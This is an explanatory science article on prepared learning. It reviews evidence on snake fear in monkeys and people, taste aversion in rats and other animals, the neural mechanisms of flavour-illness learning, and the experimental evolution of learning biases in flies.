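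Experiments on people also produce much weaker fears than those seen in the monkeys. Researchers cannot ethically terrify volunteers, so they usually give them mild shocks and measure how much they sweat. Interest can affect sweating as well as fear. The monkeys gave up food and were visibly distressed. Cook and Mineka tested them two to five days after the last tape, and in earlier experiments the fear of snakes had lasted at least three months.

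It is less clear what the monkeys recognised. The toys did not move or smell, so movement and odour cannot explain the results. Monkeys might inherit a rough template of a snake, or respond to some feature that snakes and crocodiles share but flowers and rabbits lack. Two pairs of objects are too few to tell. Cook and Mineka suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but would not have hunted monkeys.

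Cook and Mineka had little direct evidence that crocodiles hunted the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, so the monkeys may have feared the toy crocodile only because it looks somewhat like a snake. They also proposed testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes. If those primates learned to fear snakes just as easily, the danger from snakes would be a poor explanation for why rhesus monkeys learn this fear so easily.

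### Conditioning people with pictures

In 1975 Arne Öhman and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of snakes or of neutral things such as houses, and paired the pictures with one or five shocks. They measured skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats. After a single shock, people kept responding to the snake over ten further trials without shocks. Responses to neutral pictures did not last as long, even after five shocks. People who received shocks at other times did not keep up the same response to snakes, so sensitisation could not explain the whole effect.

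Most later experiments showed each person two pictures of the same general kind, such as a snake and a spider, and paired only one of them with shocks. Researchers then compared the difference between a person's responses to the two pictures with the same difference for a flower and a mushroom. If shocks just made people more nervous about dangerous animals, responses to the snake and the spider should rise together. People usually learned the pairing so quickly with either kind of picture that preparedness showed up only as slower extinction of responses to the snake or spider.

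There is some evidence that the learning is selective in people too. In 1978 Öhman and colleagues used the pictures as warning signals for a task that required quick reactions. Early in extinction, responses to the flower or mushroom signal persisted more than responses to the snake or spider signal, the opposite of what happened with shocks. Critics replied that people had shown little sign of learning the signals in the first place.

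Experiments by Edwin Cook and colleagues in 1986 suggested that the kind of harm matters. Snakes and spiders had a clear advantage only when the harm involved touch, as a bite does. During extinction, people responded to 43 per cent of the snake or spider pictures that had been paired with such harm, compared with 36 per cent of those that had not. For neutral pictures, the figures were 27 and 25 per cent. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but a direct comparison using data from 292 people found no significant difference between the two gaps.

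### How large is the human effect?

That comparison comes from a reanalysis by Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*. In the original review, Åhs and colleagues covered 32 experiments on snakes and spiders, with 1,887 participants in total. Extinction was significantly slower for these animals than for neutral pictures in only 10 of the experiments. They concluded that preparedness does not explain phobias, and suggested that the early successes may have come from journals' preference for positive results.

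Del Giudice objected that counting successes is misleading when experiments are small, because they can easily miss a real effect. He estimated the size of the effect at .035 using adjusted partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in people's responses that the effect accounts for after other effects are removed. Without the experiments from Öhman's group, the estimate fell to .012.

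Researchers would need about 100 to 230 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of .012, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two pictures match. A typical experiment had 54 participants, which gave it a 27 to 54 per cent chance of detecting it. At the middle estimate of 36 per cent, 27 such experiments would produce about ten significant results. Because Cook and colleagues had pooled six experiments, the review contained 27 separate tests, ten of which were significant.

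This match is less reassuring when the results are ordered by date. Del Giudice corrected the count of significant results to 11, eight of which appeared between 1975 and 1981. Only three of the 18 later tests were significant. A small effect could produce so few by chance, but the early results may also have been partly due to luck or selective reporting.

Del Giudice therefore examined how strong the significant results were. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. If there were none, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, while a real effect should produce more very small ones. He found more very small ones, even when he left out the one or two strongest results. But most of the 11 significant results came from the early experiments, so this is not much of an independent check on them.

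He concludes that the effect is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed, and perhaps too weak to explain phobias. He recommends large, preregistered experiments, with methods and planned analysis published before data collection. The monkeys' fears were much stronger, but their frightening experiences were also more intense than a mild shock, so we can't tell from the human estimate how strongly people can learn to fear a snake outside the laboratory.

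### Expectation as an alternative

People may learn to fear snakes easily because they already expect snakes to bring harm. Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, called this an *expectancy bias*. He argued that its strength depends on how dangerous a thing seems, how well it fits the kind of harm that follows and how much the person already feared it. Culture and personal experience affect all of these, so the bias does not require an evolved link between snakes and harm.

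Michael Dawson and colleagues had already found evidence in 1986 that expectation matters. They disguised a conditioning experiment as a memory test, so that people took longer to notice which picture came before the shocks. Until they noticed, people did not sweat more at that picture, even if it showed a snake or spider. During extinction, their expectations and sweating faded together, but more slowly for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms.

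Öhman and Mineka reply that fear does not always match expectation. In 1991 Anne Schell and colleagues brought people back one or six months after conditioning, gave them one more shock with the original picture and then began a long extinction period. People stopped expecting shocks at about the same point for both kinds of picture, but some of those who had learned about snakes or spiders still sweated more at the picture that had come with shocks. This happened only if the original shocks had come half a second after the picture appeared, not eight seconds after.

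Expectations about modern dangers also seem to fade sooner. In one type of experiment, people see pictures of dangerous and harmless things, and each kind is equally likely to be followed by a shock. Beforehand, people expect more shocks after snakes and damaged electrical outlets than after harmless things. Afterward, they overestimate the number of shocks only for snakes. But their expectations during the experiment differ less clearly between ancient and modern dangers, so the result depends partly on when researchers ask.

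Davey also argued that some monkeys react differently to different predators, and that the filmed monkeys had really been looking at snakes. The observers might therefore have recognised the behaviour as a reaction to a snake, and ignored it when it seemed to be directed at a flower. Öhman and Mineka answer that there is no evidence that rhesus monkeys have different reactions for different predators. The observers also learned to fear a toy crocodile from the same behaviour. And if a monkey that has never met a snake can tell that a snake alarm does not belong with a flower, it must already have some idea of what a snake looks like.

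Davey's account explains fear learning in people better than in monkeys. He accepted that expectancy biases and evolved predispositions could coexist, and Öhman and Mineka point out that evolution could also have shaped people's expectations.

### Telling people that the shocks are over

Seligman's prediction about reasoning has held up less well than his others. In 1977, Kenneth Hugdahl and Öhman told volunteers that they would receive no more shocks. People who had learned to fear circles or triangles stopped responding at once, but those who had learned to fear snakes or spiders kept responding. Soares and Öhman found the same in 1993. Both teams excluded participants who said they had doubted the instruction, but neither measured what the rest actually expected.

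Ney, Luck and colleagues (2022) write in *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* that later work contradicts these findings. They cite several experiments, including one by Camilla Luck and colleagues, in which people's fear did not resist the instruction even when the pictures showed dangerous animals or angry faces. A defender of Seligman can point to a 1992 experiment by Davey himself, in which people's responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer than their responses to neutral pictures even after he told them that the harm was over.

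Slow extinction does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Ney and colleagues combined data from 157 people who had received shocks paired with either angry or neutral faces. The two groups learned equally fast, but the response to angry faces faded more slowly when the shocks stopped without any announcement. Prepared fears could fade slowly through experience yet still respond to a trustworthy explanation. This would fit a danger prior that only changes how much evidence a person needs, but not Seligman's idea that prepared fears follow different rules from other learning.

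### Rewarding pictures also condition well

If prepared learning evolved to deal with danger, pleasant pictures should have no advantage over neutral ones. In *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases*, Stussi tested this by combining four experiments with 247 people. Each person saw threatening pictures (angry faces or snakes), rewarding pictures (babies, happy faces or erotic images) and neutral pictures. One picture of each kind usually came with a mild shock.

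People learned to respond to rewarding pictures faster than to neutral ones. The evidence that they also learned faster with threatening pictures was weaker. In extinction, responses to rewarding and threatening pictures lasted longer than responses to neutral ones, with no difference between the two.

Stussi compared several models of how people might have learned. In the model that fitted best, a person's expectation of a shock, *V*, changes after each picture by a fraction of the error:

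*V′ = V + η(R − V)*

*R* is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it does not. The learning rate *η* has one value when harm is greater than the person expected and another when it is less. People had a lower learning rate for the absence of a shock when the pictures were threatening or rewarding, but Stussi found no evidence of a difference in the learning rate for shocks.

If a person's expectation of a shock is 0.8 when the shocks stop, six safe pictures reduce it to about 0.09 at a rate of 0.3, but only to about 0.43 at a rate of 0.1.

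Stussi concludes that people learn readily about anything that matters to them, whether good or bad. This counts strongly against a mechanism that responds only to threats, but less strongly against an evolutionary explanation, since babies and sex have always mattered to reproduction. Sweating doesn't distinguish fear from other kinds of arousal. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, people's hearts sped up at pictures of snakes and spiders that had been paired with shocks but slowed down at neutral pictures. Measuring heart rate for babies and erotic images would help show whether people learn to fear them or only to pay attention to them.

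The monkey experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations either, because neither the flowers nor the toy rabbit had any obvious importance to the monkeys. Stussi's theory predicts that monkeys would easily learn to fear a favourite food or an infant after watching a companion recoil from it. A mechanism that responds only to threats would not produce such easy learning.

### Ancient and modern threats compared

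Guns and electrical outlets are useful comparisons because people know they are dangerous, but they are too new for natural selection to have shaped a response to them. In a 1981 experiment with 45 people, Hugdahl and Kärker found that conditioned responses to snakes and spiders extinguished more slowly than responses to outlets. Cook and colleagues later found that responses to snakes also extinguished more slowly than responses to guns, even when both were paired with a loud noise, which fits a gun better. But in 1989 Hugdahl and Johnsen found that responses to a gun pointing at the viewer, paired with a loud noise, lasted about as long as responses to a snake paired with shocks. Öhman and Mineka attribute much of this to sensitisation, because people responded strongly to the pointed gun before the noises began.

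*Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to pictures of heights, venomous snakes, firearms and airborne disease. The researchers recorded changes in the skin resistance of 119 people, about 30 for each threat. All four threats produced more reactions than the control pictures of leaves. Heights produced reactions most often, and the other three were about equal, according to the journal's news release, carried by Scimex as *Are you more afraid of modern or ancestral threats?* (2026). When people reacted, they reacted more strongly to heights and snakes than to firearms and disease.

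People did not respond to the two ancient threats in the same way, however. They rated snakes as the most frightening, but those who reported the greatest fear of snakes did not necessarily have the strongest skin responses to them. For the other three threats, the ratings matched the skin responses better. Štolhoferová suggests that reactions to snakes depend more on unconscious processing, although the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious responses.

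What people say they fear can also differ from what they develop phobias of. The editorial *Integrative advances in understanding and treating fears and phobias* describes a survey by Landová and colleagues in which people responded to 60 short descriptions of threats. They mostly associated fear with modern dangers such as electricity and car accidents. These responses are sensible given present-day risks, and they do not conflict with Seligman's theory, which is about how easily people acquire fears and how long they keep them.

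The 2026 experiment did not test that either, because it did not pair the pictures with a shock or any other harm. Its participants had also had a lifetime to learn about guns, disease, snakes and heights. Repeating the comparison between snakes and outlets with several hundred people would be a more direct test, particularly if the researchers also measured expectations and heart rate and included pictures of babies.

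## Taste aversion learned from one illness

Seligman based his theory of prepared learning partly on a discovery about rats made during radiation research. In 1951 the psychologist John Garcia joined the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco to study how radiation affects animals. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that low doses hardly changed most of what the researchers measured. But the rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came in glass ones. Garcia and his colleagues suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, and that the rats had connected this taste with feeling ill.

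They tested this by giving rats water sweetened with saccharin during irradiation. After a single pairing, the rats drank far less of it, and according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), they kept avoiding it for more than a month. Such lasting avoidance after one harmful experience is called a *one-trial aversion*. The rats seldom learned to avoid the compartment where they were irradiated, even though they had become ill there.

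### Bright, noisy water

Garcia and Robert Koelling followed up on this difference in 1966. Thirsty rats licked a spout that gave sweet water, and each lick set off a flashing light and a clicking noise. The researchers then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

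| Harm during training | Response to the sweet taste | Response to the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Strong avoidance | Little or no avoidance |
| Shock | Little or no avoidance | Strong avoidance |

This is a selective association because what the rats learned depended on the combination of cue and harm. If tastes were easier to learn about than lights and noises, the shocked rats would also have avoided the sweet water. If illness were a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Neither explanation predicts that the more effective cue would change with the type of harm.

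The rats also produced both cues themselves by licking, rather than receiving one passively. In 1968 Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues. Shocked rats avoided pellets of a particular size, while ill rats avoided a particular taste.

Domjan points out that the experiment is as informative about fear as about food, because the rats also associated shock more readily with some cues than with others. But the selectivity is not absolute. In his 1980 address, *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, Garcia noted that rats can learn to use a flavour to avoid shock, although they rely more on its smell than its taste.

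### The missing control groups

The 1966 experiment had no control groups, so it could not rule out sensitisation. Illness might make a rat wary of sweet tastes for a while, and shock might make it nervous about lights and noises, even if it had learned no connection between them. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland raised this possibility in 1976.

Van Miller and Domjan found such effects in 1981. Rats that had just received a shock avoided a new light or noise but not a new taste, and ill rats did the opposite. The shocked rats were no longer unusually wary after five minutes, and the ill rats had recovered within six hours. But Garcia and Koelling had used several training trials, so the illness or shock from one trial could have changed what the rats noticed on the next.

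Miller and Domjan therefore used a single training trial. They gave every trained rat both kinds of harm, a day apart, but only one of the harms followed the cue.

| Cue on day 1 | What followed the cue | Day 2 | Result on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light | Illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |
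| Sweet taste | Illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Sweet taste | Shock | Illness | No sign of learning |
| Sweet taste | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |

On days 3 to 5 the rats spent time unharmed in the experimental surroundings, to extinguish any fear of the place. The first two groups in the table had experienced the same light, the same kind of shock and the same kind of illness, so general nervousness cannot explain why only one of them avoided the light. Nor can it explain the matching difference between the groups trained with the sweet taste.

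Miller later found that rats also express the two aversions differently. They froze when they heard a noise that had come before a shock, but gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads when they tasted something that had come before illness. Rats seem to find the taste itself disgusting, whereas they treat the noise as a warning of shock.

Adult rats have eaten many meals, so they could have learned that feelings in the gut tend to follow tastes. To test this, Domjan and Gayle Gemberling trained one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used a smooth cardboard floor in place of the light and noise. Pups that were made ill learned to avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and pups that were shocked learned to avoid cardboard but not saccharin. Experience in the womb could still have contributed, but a day-old pup has had very little chance to learn which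 harms follow which cues.

The evidence for the full crossed pattern comes from few laboratories. Domjan counts about 3,000 published reports of taste aversions, but fewer than a dozen compare both kinds of cue with both kinds of harm. He and his colleagues wrote five of those.

### Finding the cause of an illness

Poison often takes hours to act, and by then a rat has seen, heard and smelled many other things. In most conditioning experiments with lights or noises, animals learn little if more than a few seconds separate the cue from the harm. Garcia and his colleagues showed in 1966 that rats would avoid saccharin even when they got the drug that made them ill 75 minutes after drinking it. Other researchers soon extended the gap to several hours.

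A prior can make this problem manageable. Suppose that a rat eats one new food and one familiar food, sees a flash of light and later falls ill. Suppose also that exactly one of these caused the illness, and that the illness fits all three equally well. The rat's inherited bias and its experience of the familiar food give the new taste a prior weight of 0.10, the familiar taste 0.005 and the light 0.0001. These numbers are only illustrative. The new taste's share of the blame is then

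*0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.95*

The familiar taste gets just under 5 per cent of the blame and the light about 0.1 per cent. If the rat had seen or heard 100 different things instead of one, the new taste would still get about 87 per cent. A rat that gave all 102 events equal weight would put only about 1 per cent of the blame on each, and would need to fall ill many times to find the cause. If the harm were a shock to the feet instead of illness, the light would need a much larger weight than the taste. The prior weight of a cue therefore depends on the kind of harm.

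### Why long delays weaken the aversion

Rats learn a taste aversion only if illness follows within a limited time. In one experiment, rats poisoned six hours after drinking sugar water formed no significant aversion to it. Kalat and Rozin (1973) considered several possible reasons for this in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*.

A lingering aftertaste might let rats connect a taste with a later illness, but earlier experiments had shown that they could learn without an aftertaste. Samuel Revusky had suggested that rats associate illness with the most recent suitable cue. On his account, only tastes and smells are suitable, and a rat meets few of them between meals, so nothing displaces the original taste. But learning was weaker after longer delays even in rats that tasted nothing else in between, so the memory of the taste might also fade.

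Kalat and Rozin proposed instead that the rats gradually learn that the food is safe. To test this, they gave some rats a protein solution half an hour before poisoning them, others the same solution four hours before, and a third group the solution at both times. If the memory fades, the third group should have formed at least as strong an aversion as the half-hour group, because it had tasted the solution just as recently. But its aversion was weaker, about the same as the four-hour group's. Kalat and Rozin found the same pattern in four experiments with three solutions, although they used shorter delays with salt water. The strength of the aversion depended mostly on the time since the rats had *first* tasted the solution.

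Rats also remember a taste for much longer than six hours. A single drink three weeks before the poisoning reduced their chance of forming an aversion about as much as a single drink the day before. In the worked example, safe hours after the first meal would lower the new taste's weight. If the weight fell from 0.10 to 0.005, the two foods would share the blame for a later illness almost equally.

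Kalat and Rozin acknowledged that a rat might learn that the taste predicts nothing in particular, rather than that it is safe. Either way, the rat would be slower to associate the taste with illness later.

Learning over long delays also develops separately from selective association. The day-old pups already linked illness to taste, but they learned to avoid saccharin only if the injection came straight after they tasted it. A delay of 30 minutes prevented the learning.

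### How the brain bridges the gap

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, looked for where the mouse brain links flavour with illness. They gave mice a sweetened grape drink that was new to some and familiar to others from four earlier days. Half an hour later, they injected all the mice with lithium chloride, which causes gut discomfort. Two days later, the mice for which the drink had been new avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

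The researchers also recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala. A new flavour activated 34 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for a familiar flavour and 11 per cent for water. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so the brain did not link the flavour to the later illness by keeping them active. When the illness began, it reactivated mainly the neurons that had responded to the new flavour.

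The illness signal came from CGRP neurons, hindbrain cells named after a signalling molecule they produce. Even without lithium, switching these cells on with light half an hour after a drink taught mice to avoid a new flavour, but not a familiar one. Destroying the cells impaired learning and stopped illness from selectively reactivating the flavour neurons.

The flavour neurons that the signal reactivated most strongly also responded more to the flavour when the mice next tasted it. When mice repeatedly drank a flavour without becoming ill, the amygdala's response to it weakened, much as one would expect from Kalat and Rozin's theory. Zimmerman and colleagues describe the reactivation of recent flavours by illness as a built-in prior.

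The researchers have not shown that the reactivation itself causes the aversion. They were still testing this when the paper appeared, according to The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain*. The mice had also tasted only one new flavour, so it is unclear whether the mechanism could link illness to the right flavour after a meal with several new ones.

Something must also mark the flavour neurons between the drink and the illness. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours increase the activity of an enzyme, protein kinase A, which may make the neurons easier to reactivate. In *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) identified another candidate, the signalling chemical acetylcholine. Hindbrain cells that overlap with the CGRP neurons release acetylcholine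 into the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to help connect the two events. Experiments in living mice confirmed that acetylcholine aids the learning.

CGRP neurons also respond to drinking. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, found that 23 per cent of them responded within seconds when mice drank a liquid food, 43 per cent responded to lithium, and only 4 per cent responded to both. Silencing CGRP neurons only while the mice drank a new sweet solution prevented them from forming an aversion later, even though they drank as much as usual. Learning the aversion therefore seems to require these neurons both during drinking and during the later illness.

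The taste cortex changes as well. In *Neural coding in gustatory cortex reflects consumption decisions*, Raymond, Chapman and colleagues (2026) found that the pattern of responses across the whole population of neurons shifted after mice learned to avoid salt. The number of salt-responsive neurons did not increase, and their responses did not get stronger.

### Eating a little and waiting

Learning from one illness helps a rat only if it survives. During the Second World War, the zoologist Charles Elton and his colleagues tried to develop ways of poisoning rats and mice for the British war effort. American Scientist reports that the animals often ate only a little bait, became very ill, recovered and refused it from then on. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* attributes their survival to neophobia, their caution toward unfamiliar food.

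Suppose 1 gram of a poisoned food makes a rat ill, 5 grams kill it and a full meal is 10 grams. A rat that eats a full meal dies. If it eats 2 grams and waits, it falls ill but survives, associates the illness with the new taste and avoids that taste afterwards. The wait matters as much as the small helping, because two more helpings before the illness began would bring the total to 6 grams, which is enough to kill it.

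Learned taste aversion protects a rat only if the dose that makes it ill is well below the dose that kills it, and if the illness begins before the rat decides that the food is safe. Kalat and Rozin found that one drink was enough to make a solution familiar, so if a poison took several days to cause symptoms, the rat could return for full meals and not link the illness to the food.

Julian Rzóska, who worked with Elton, found that rats that had learned to refuse a poisoned bait readily ate the same poison in a different food. They had learned to avoid the food rather than the poison, so each new bait put them at risk again. A sick rat has some extra protection because it is even warier of new flavours until it recovers.

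### Quail, hawks and vampire bats

If natural selection shaped these biases, they should vary with how a species finds food and how often it meets poison. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues compared rats with bobwhite quail, which feed largely by sight. Both species learned in one trial to avoid flavoured water if a drug made them ill half an hour later. Only the quail also learned to avoid unflavoured water darkened with dye, and colour was a better cue than taste for them.

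The result fits an evolutionary explanation, but the experiment lacked the crossed design that made Garcia's convincing. Quail may notice colours more than tastes regardless of what kind of harm follows.

Not all other birds behave like quail. Gaston (1980) found that chicks learned to avoid a sugar solution by its colour, but not when its taste was the only new cue. In an experiment described by Garcia, pigeons learned to avoid salty water well but blue water poorly. But after drinking water that was both blue and salty, they avoided blue water even without the salt.

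A distinctive taste also helped hawks learn to avoid a colour. Hawks that fell ill after eating a black mouse refused both black mice and white mice. If the black mouse had also tasted unusual, they retreated from the next black mouse on sight but still ate white ones. The taste seems to have led the hawks to link their illness to the mouse, after which they could use its colour to avoid another without biting it. Conservationists have similarly used taste aversions to train wild predators to avoid toxic toads.

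Rats also have some ability to connect illness with sight. Galef and Dalrymple, in *Toxicosis-based aversions to visual cues in rats*, found that rats formed stronger aversions to the appearance of food than to that of the food bin or the chamber. The light in Garcia and Koelling's experiment may have been a poor cue partly because it was not a feature of the water. But this cannot explain the pellet experiment, because size is a feature of the food and ill rats still avoided the taste rather than the size.

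Vampire bats provide a different test, because they eat only blood and probably seldom encounter poison. Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003), in *An exception to the rule*, compared them with one insect-eating bat and two fruit-eating species. According to Milius, in *Vampire bats don't learn from bad lunch*, the researchers flavoured the vampire bats' cow blood with citric acid and the other bats' food with cinnamon. Either immediately after the bats ate or an hour later, they gave them an injection that made them vomit. The fruit and insect eaters barely touched cinnamon-flavoured food afterwards. The vampire bats had been just as visibly sick but showed no significant aversion to the flavoured blood, even when the injection had immediately followed the meal.

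Ratcliffe and colleagues conclude that taste aversion is a specialised form of learning, which vampire bats may have lost because they no longer needed it. Many animals have it, from molluscs and insects to birds and mammals. *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* describes one example. It is therefore more likely that vampire bats lost it than that the three other bats each gained it separately. Vampire bats do not seem to be poor learners in general. *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior* notes that they have unusually large brains for bats of their size, and that their young show reduced neophobia.

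Vampire bats are only one species, and they differ from the other three in many ways besides diet. The researchers also used a different flavour for them, though earlier tests had shown that they could detect it. Testing other animals with equally safe and narrow diets would be more informative, especially if their close relatives eat a wide range of foods.

### Blaming the wrong food

The rats in Garcia's laboratory mistakenly learned to avoid saccharin when radiation or lithium had made them ill. Cancer patients make the same mistake about food they ate before chemotherapy made them sick.

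In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein tested for learned taste aversions in children receiving chemotherapy that caused nausea or vomiting. According to *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, she randomly assigned some to eat an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream before treatment and others to play with a toy. Bernstein's *Development of food aversions during illness* describes a further group that ate the ice cream but did not receive the nauseating drugs. Some weeks later, the children who had received both the ice cream and the drugs were much less willing to eat the ice cream than those who had received only one. Bernstein found similar aversions in adult patients.

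People can also develop aversions to ordinary foods in this way. Degeorge (2023), in *The prevalence of conditioned taste aversions in cancer patients receiving chemotherapy*, interviewed 100 patients, of whom 42 reported aversions to a total of 103 foods. The most common were sources of protein such as meat and fish, and losing several of these is a serious problem for someone already ill. About half of the aversions spread to similar foods. Interviews cannot establish that the treatment caused each aversion, because cancer itself can change what people like to eat.

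A taste aversion may persist even after a person learns that something else caused the illness. *Classical Conditioning* recounts that Seligman fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce and afterwards could not bear the sauce. He later learned that he had probably had flu, but the aversion remained. One anecdote proves little, but it fits how rats respond to a food after it has been followed by illness. They seem to find the food disgusting rather than merely expect it to make them ill.

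Bernstein and her colleagues found a way to use the tendency to associate illness with new foods. Children who ate an unfamiliar food, such as the ice cream, before chemotherapy tended to develop an aversion to that food and were less likely to be put off the foods they normally ate.

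## Which dangers natural selection can encode

Vampire bats probably lost taste aversion because blood so rarely poisoned them. An animal's danger priors depend on what harmed its ancestors, but a danger can kill a great many ancestors and still leave no prior behind. Natural selection can produce a danger prior only under these conditions:

- The danger recurs over many generations.
- The animal's unlearned senses can pick up a cue.
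- The cue is reliable enough to act on.
- Some individuals survive, and they differ from the dead by inheritance.
- The animal can make a useful response.
- The response saves more offspring than it loses.

Firearms have not recurred as a danger over enough generations for natural selection to encode a fear of them. People have used guns for roughly 700 years, or about 28 generations. In that time, the avoiding variant in the earlier example, with a net advantage of 1.5 per cent, would have risen from 1 person in 1,000 to only about 1.5 in 1,000. Mains electricity has existed for fewer than six generations.

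People can react to suffocation without learning that it is dangerous because the body senses carbon dioxide. The gas builds up in the blood whenever an animal cannot breathe freely, and it makes the blood more acidic. Sensors in the brainstem and arteries detect this change, and people who breathe air rich in carbon dioxide gasp and often panic. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues gave carbon dioxide to three people with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain. All three panicked, although one had shown almost no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films.

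Carbon monoxide suffocates too, by taking oxygen's place in red blood cells. People have breathed it, and died from it, since they first lit fires in caves and huts. But it has no colour or smell, the body's oxygen sensors hardly respond to it, and the headache and dizziness it causes come late and feel like flu. Without a clear cue to the gas itself, selection could not produce a fear of it. Smoke could have served as a cue, because an open fire gives off both, but a faulty boiler can produce the gas without visible smoke.

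Natural selection can encode a danger only if surviving it depends on something that parents pass on. Whether lightning kills a deer depends mostly on where the deer is standing, so the fawns of survivors are no better at avoiding lightning. The animal also has to be able to do something about the danger. A rat pup that cannot yet walk cannot flee, which may be why some of its defences appear only at about the age when it starts to leave the nest. A response can also do more harm than good. A wood duckling that refused to jump, for example, could not leave its tree hole.

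### How reliable a cue has to be

The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens have worked out when selection should favour learning over an inborn response. *What Associative Learning in Insects Tells Us* (Hollis and Guillette, 2015) traces the idea to a distinction Stephens drew in 1991 between predictability within a lifetime, where what an animal learns today still holds tomorrow, and predictability between generations, where what was right for the parents is right for their young.

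In the version that Dunlap and Stephens published in 2009, *q* is the reliability of the cues an animal can learn from, and *p* is the reliability of a fixed response. Selection favours learning when

*q > p*

Suppose a fly that learns from experience picks the better of two egg-laying sites 80 per cent of the time. It will leave more young than a fly with an inborn preference that is right 60 per cent of the time. But if the inborn preference is right 95 per cent of the time, learning only introduces mistakes. Dunlap and Stephens tested this on fruit flies, and Hollis and Guillette report that populations lost the ability to learn when fixed behaviour was more reliable.

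The same reasoning extends to prepared learning. When an animal can learn from several cues, it should learn best from the one with the highest *q*, as long as that *q* exceeds *p*. Dunlap and Stephens tested this prediction in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014).

Researchers gave flies two egg-laying sites that differed in both colour and smell, and paired one site with quinine. In some populations, colour always marked the quinine, while odour marked it only half the time, which is no better than chance with two sites. In others, odour was reliable and colour was not. In the rest, both cues were reliable or neither was.

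According to Carter's summary in *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016), flies from populations where odour had been a reliable cue had, after 40 generations, become better at learning to link quinine with odour and worse at linking it with colour. Where only colour had been reliable, the flies learned better about colour. Stephens stresses in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014) that the researchers built environments and let selection act through the flies' reproductive success, rather than picking out good learners to breed.

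Earlier accounts of prepared learning started from what animals learn easily and then looked for a history that would explain it. Dunlap described this approach to UMSL, the news service of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, as "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". Her experiment set the history first and then tested what the animals learned, which makes it the best evidence that selection can produce prepared learning.

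The result is narrower than Garcia and Koelling's. Quinine was the only harm tested, so the flies may have evolved to learn more from smells in general, without a special link between smell and bitterness. Testing a second kind of harm, such as a shock, would show whether the bias depends on what follows the cue. Carter makes a similar point about bats. Flower-feeding bats learn the location of food at once but can take more than 5,000 trials to learn its shape, whereas a Natterer's bat, which eats insects, learned to associate a bowl's shape with mealworms after one accident. This difference fits the model, because flowers stay put and insects move. But Carter would like to know whether an insect-eating bat that is slow to learn where food is would quickly learn where to hide.

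Nobody knows what changed inside the flies. Lotem and Halpern treat prepared learning as an adjustment to an ordinary learning mechanism. On that view, selection would have changed how much weight each kind of experience adds to memory.

The fly *Drosophila sechellia* lives almost entirely on noni, a fruit that is toxic to most flies, while its close wild relative *D. simulans* eats many fruits. In *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, Burns and Saltz (2024) let flies of both species choose between two foods or two black-and-white patterns, added quinine to one option, then offered the choice again without it. *D. simulans* did not learn in any version of the test. *D. sechellia* learned to avoid the food that had contained quinine but moved *towards* the pattern that had been paired with it, which a simple account of danger would not predict. This suggests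 that learning about taste and learning about sight can evolve separately, though not always in a useful direction. Burns and Saltz also compared four inbred lines within each species and found no differences in learning. Selection needs inherited differences, but four lines are too few to show that none exist.

How often a cue comes up matters as well. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, name reliability and frequency together as what determines when prepared learning should evolve. A simple way to combine them is

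*gain = f · (q − p) · b − c*

where *f* is the number of times in a life that the cue can guide a choice, *b* is the benefit of choosing correctly and *c* is the cost of being able to learn from the cue. Suppose *p* is 0.5. A perfect cue that comes up once in a lifetime is worth 0.5*b*, before costs. A cue that is right 80 per cent of the time but comes up ten times is worth 3*b*, or six times as much. Rare dangers with excellent warning signs may therefore leave less of a mark on learning than common dangers with mediocre ones.

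### Fixed responses, prepared associations and general learning

What an animal should inherit depends on which parts of the danger stay the same.

| What stays constant | What selection should favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same cue signals the same danger in every generation | A fixed response | A dark shape growing overhead |
| The kind of cue is constant, but the particular cue changes | A prepared association | Taste and illness |
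| Even the kind of cue changes, but lessons hold for a lifetime | General learning | A tone before a shock |
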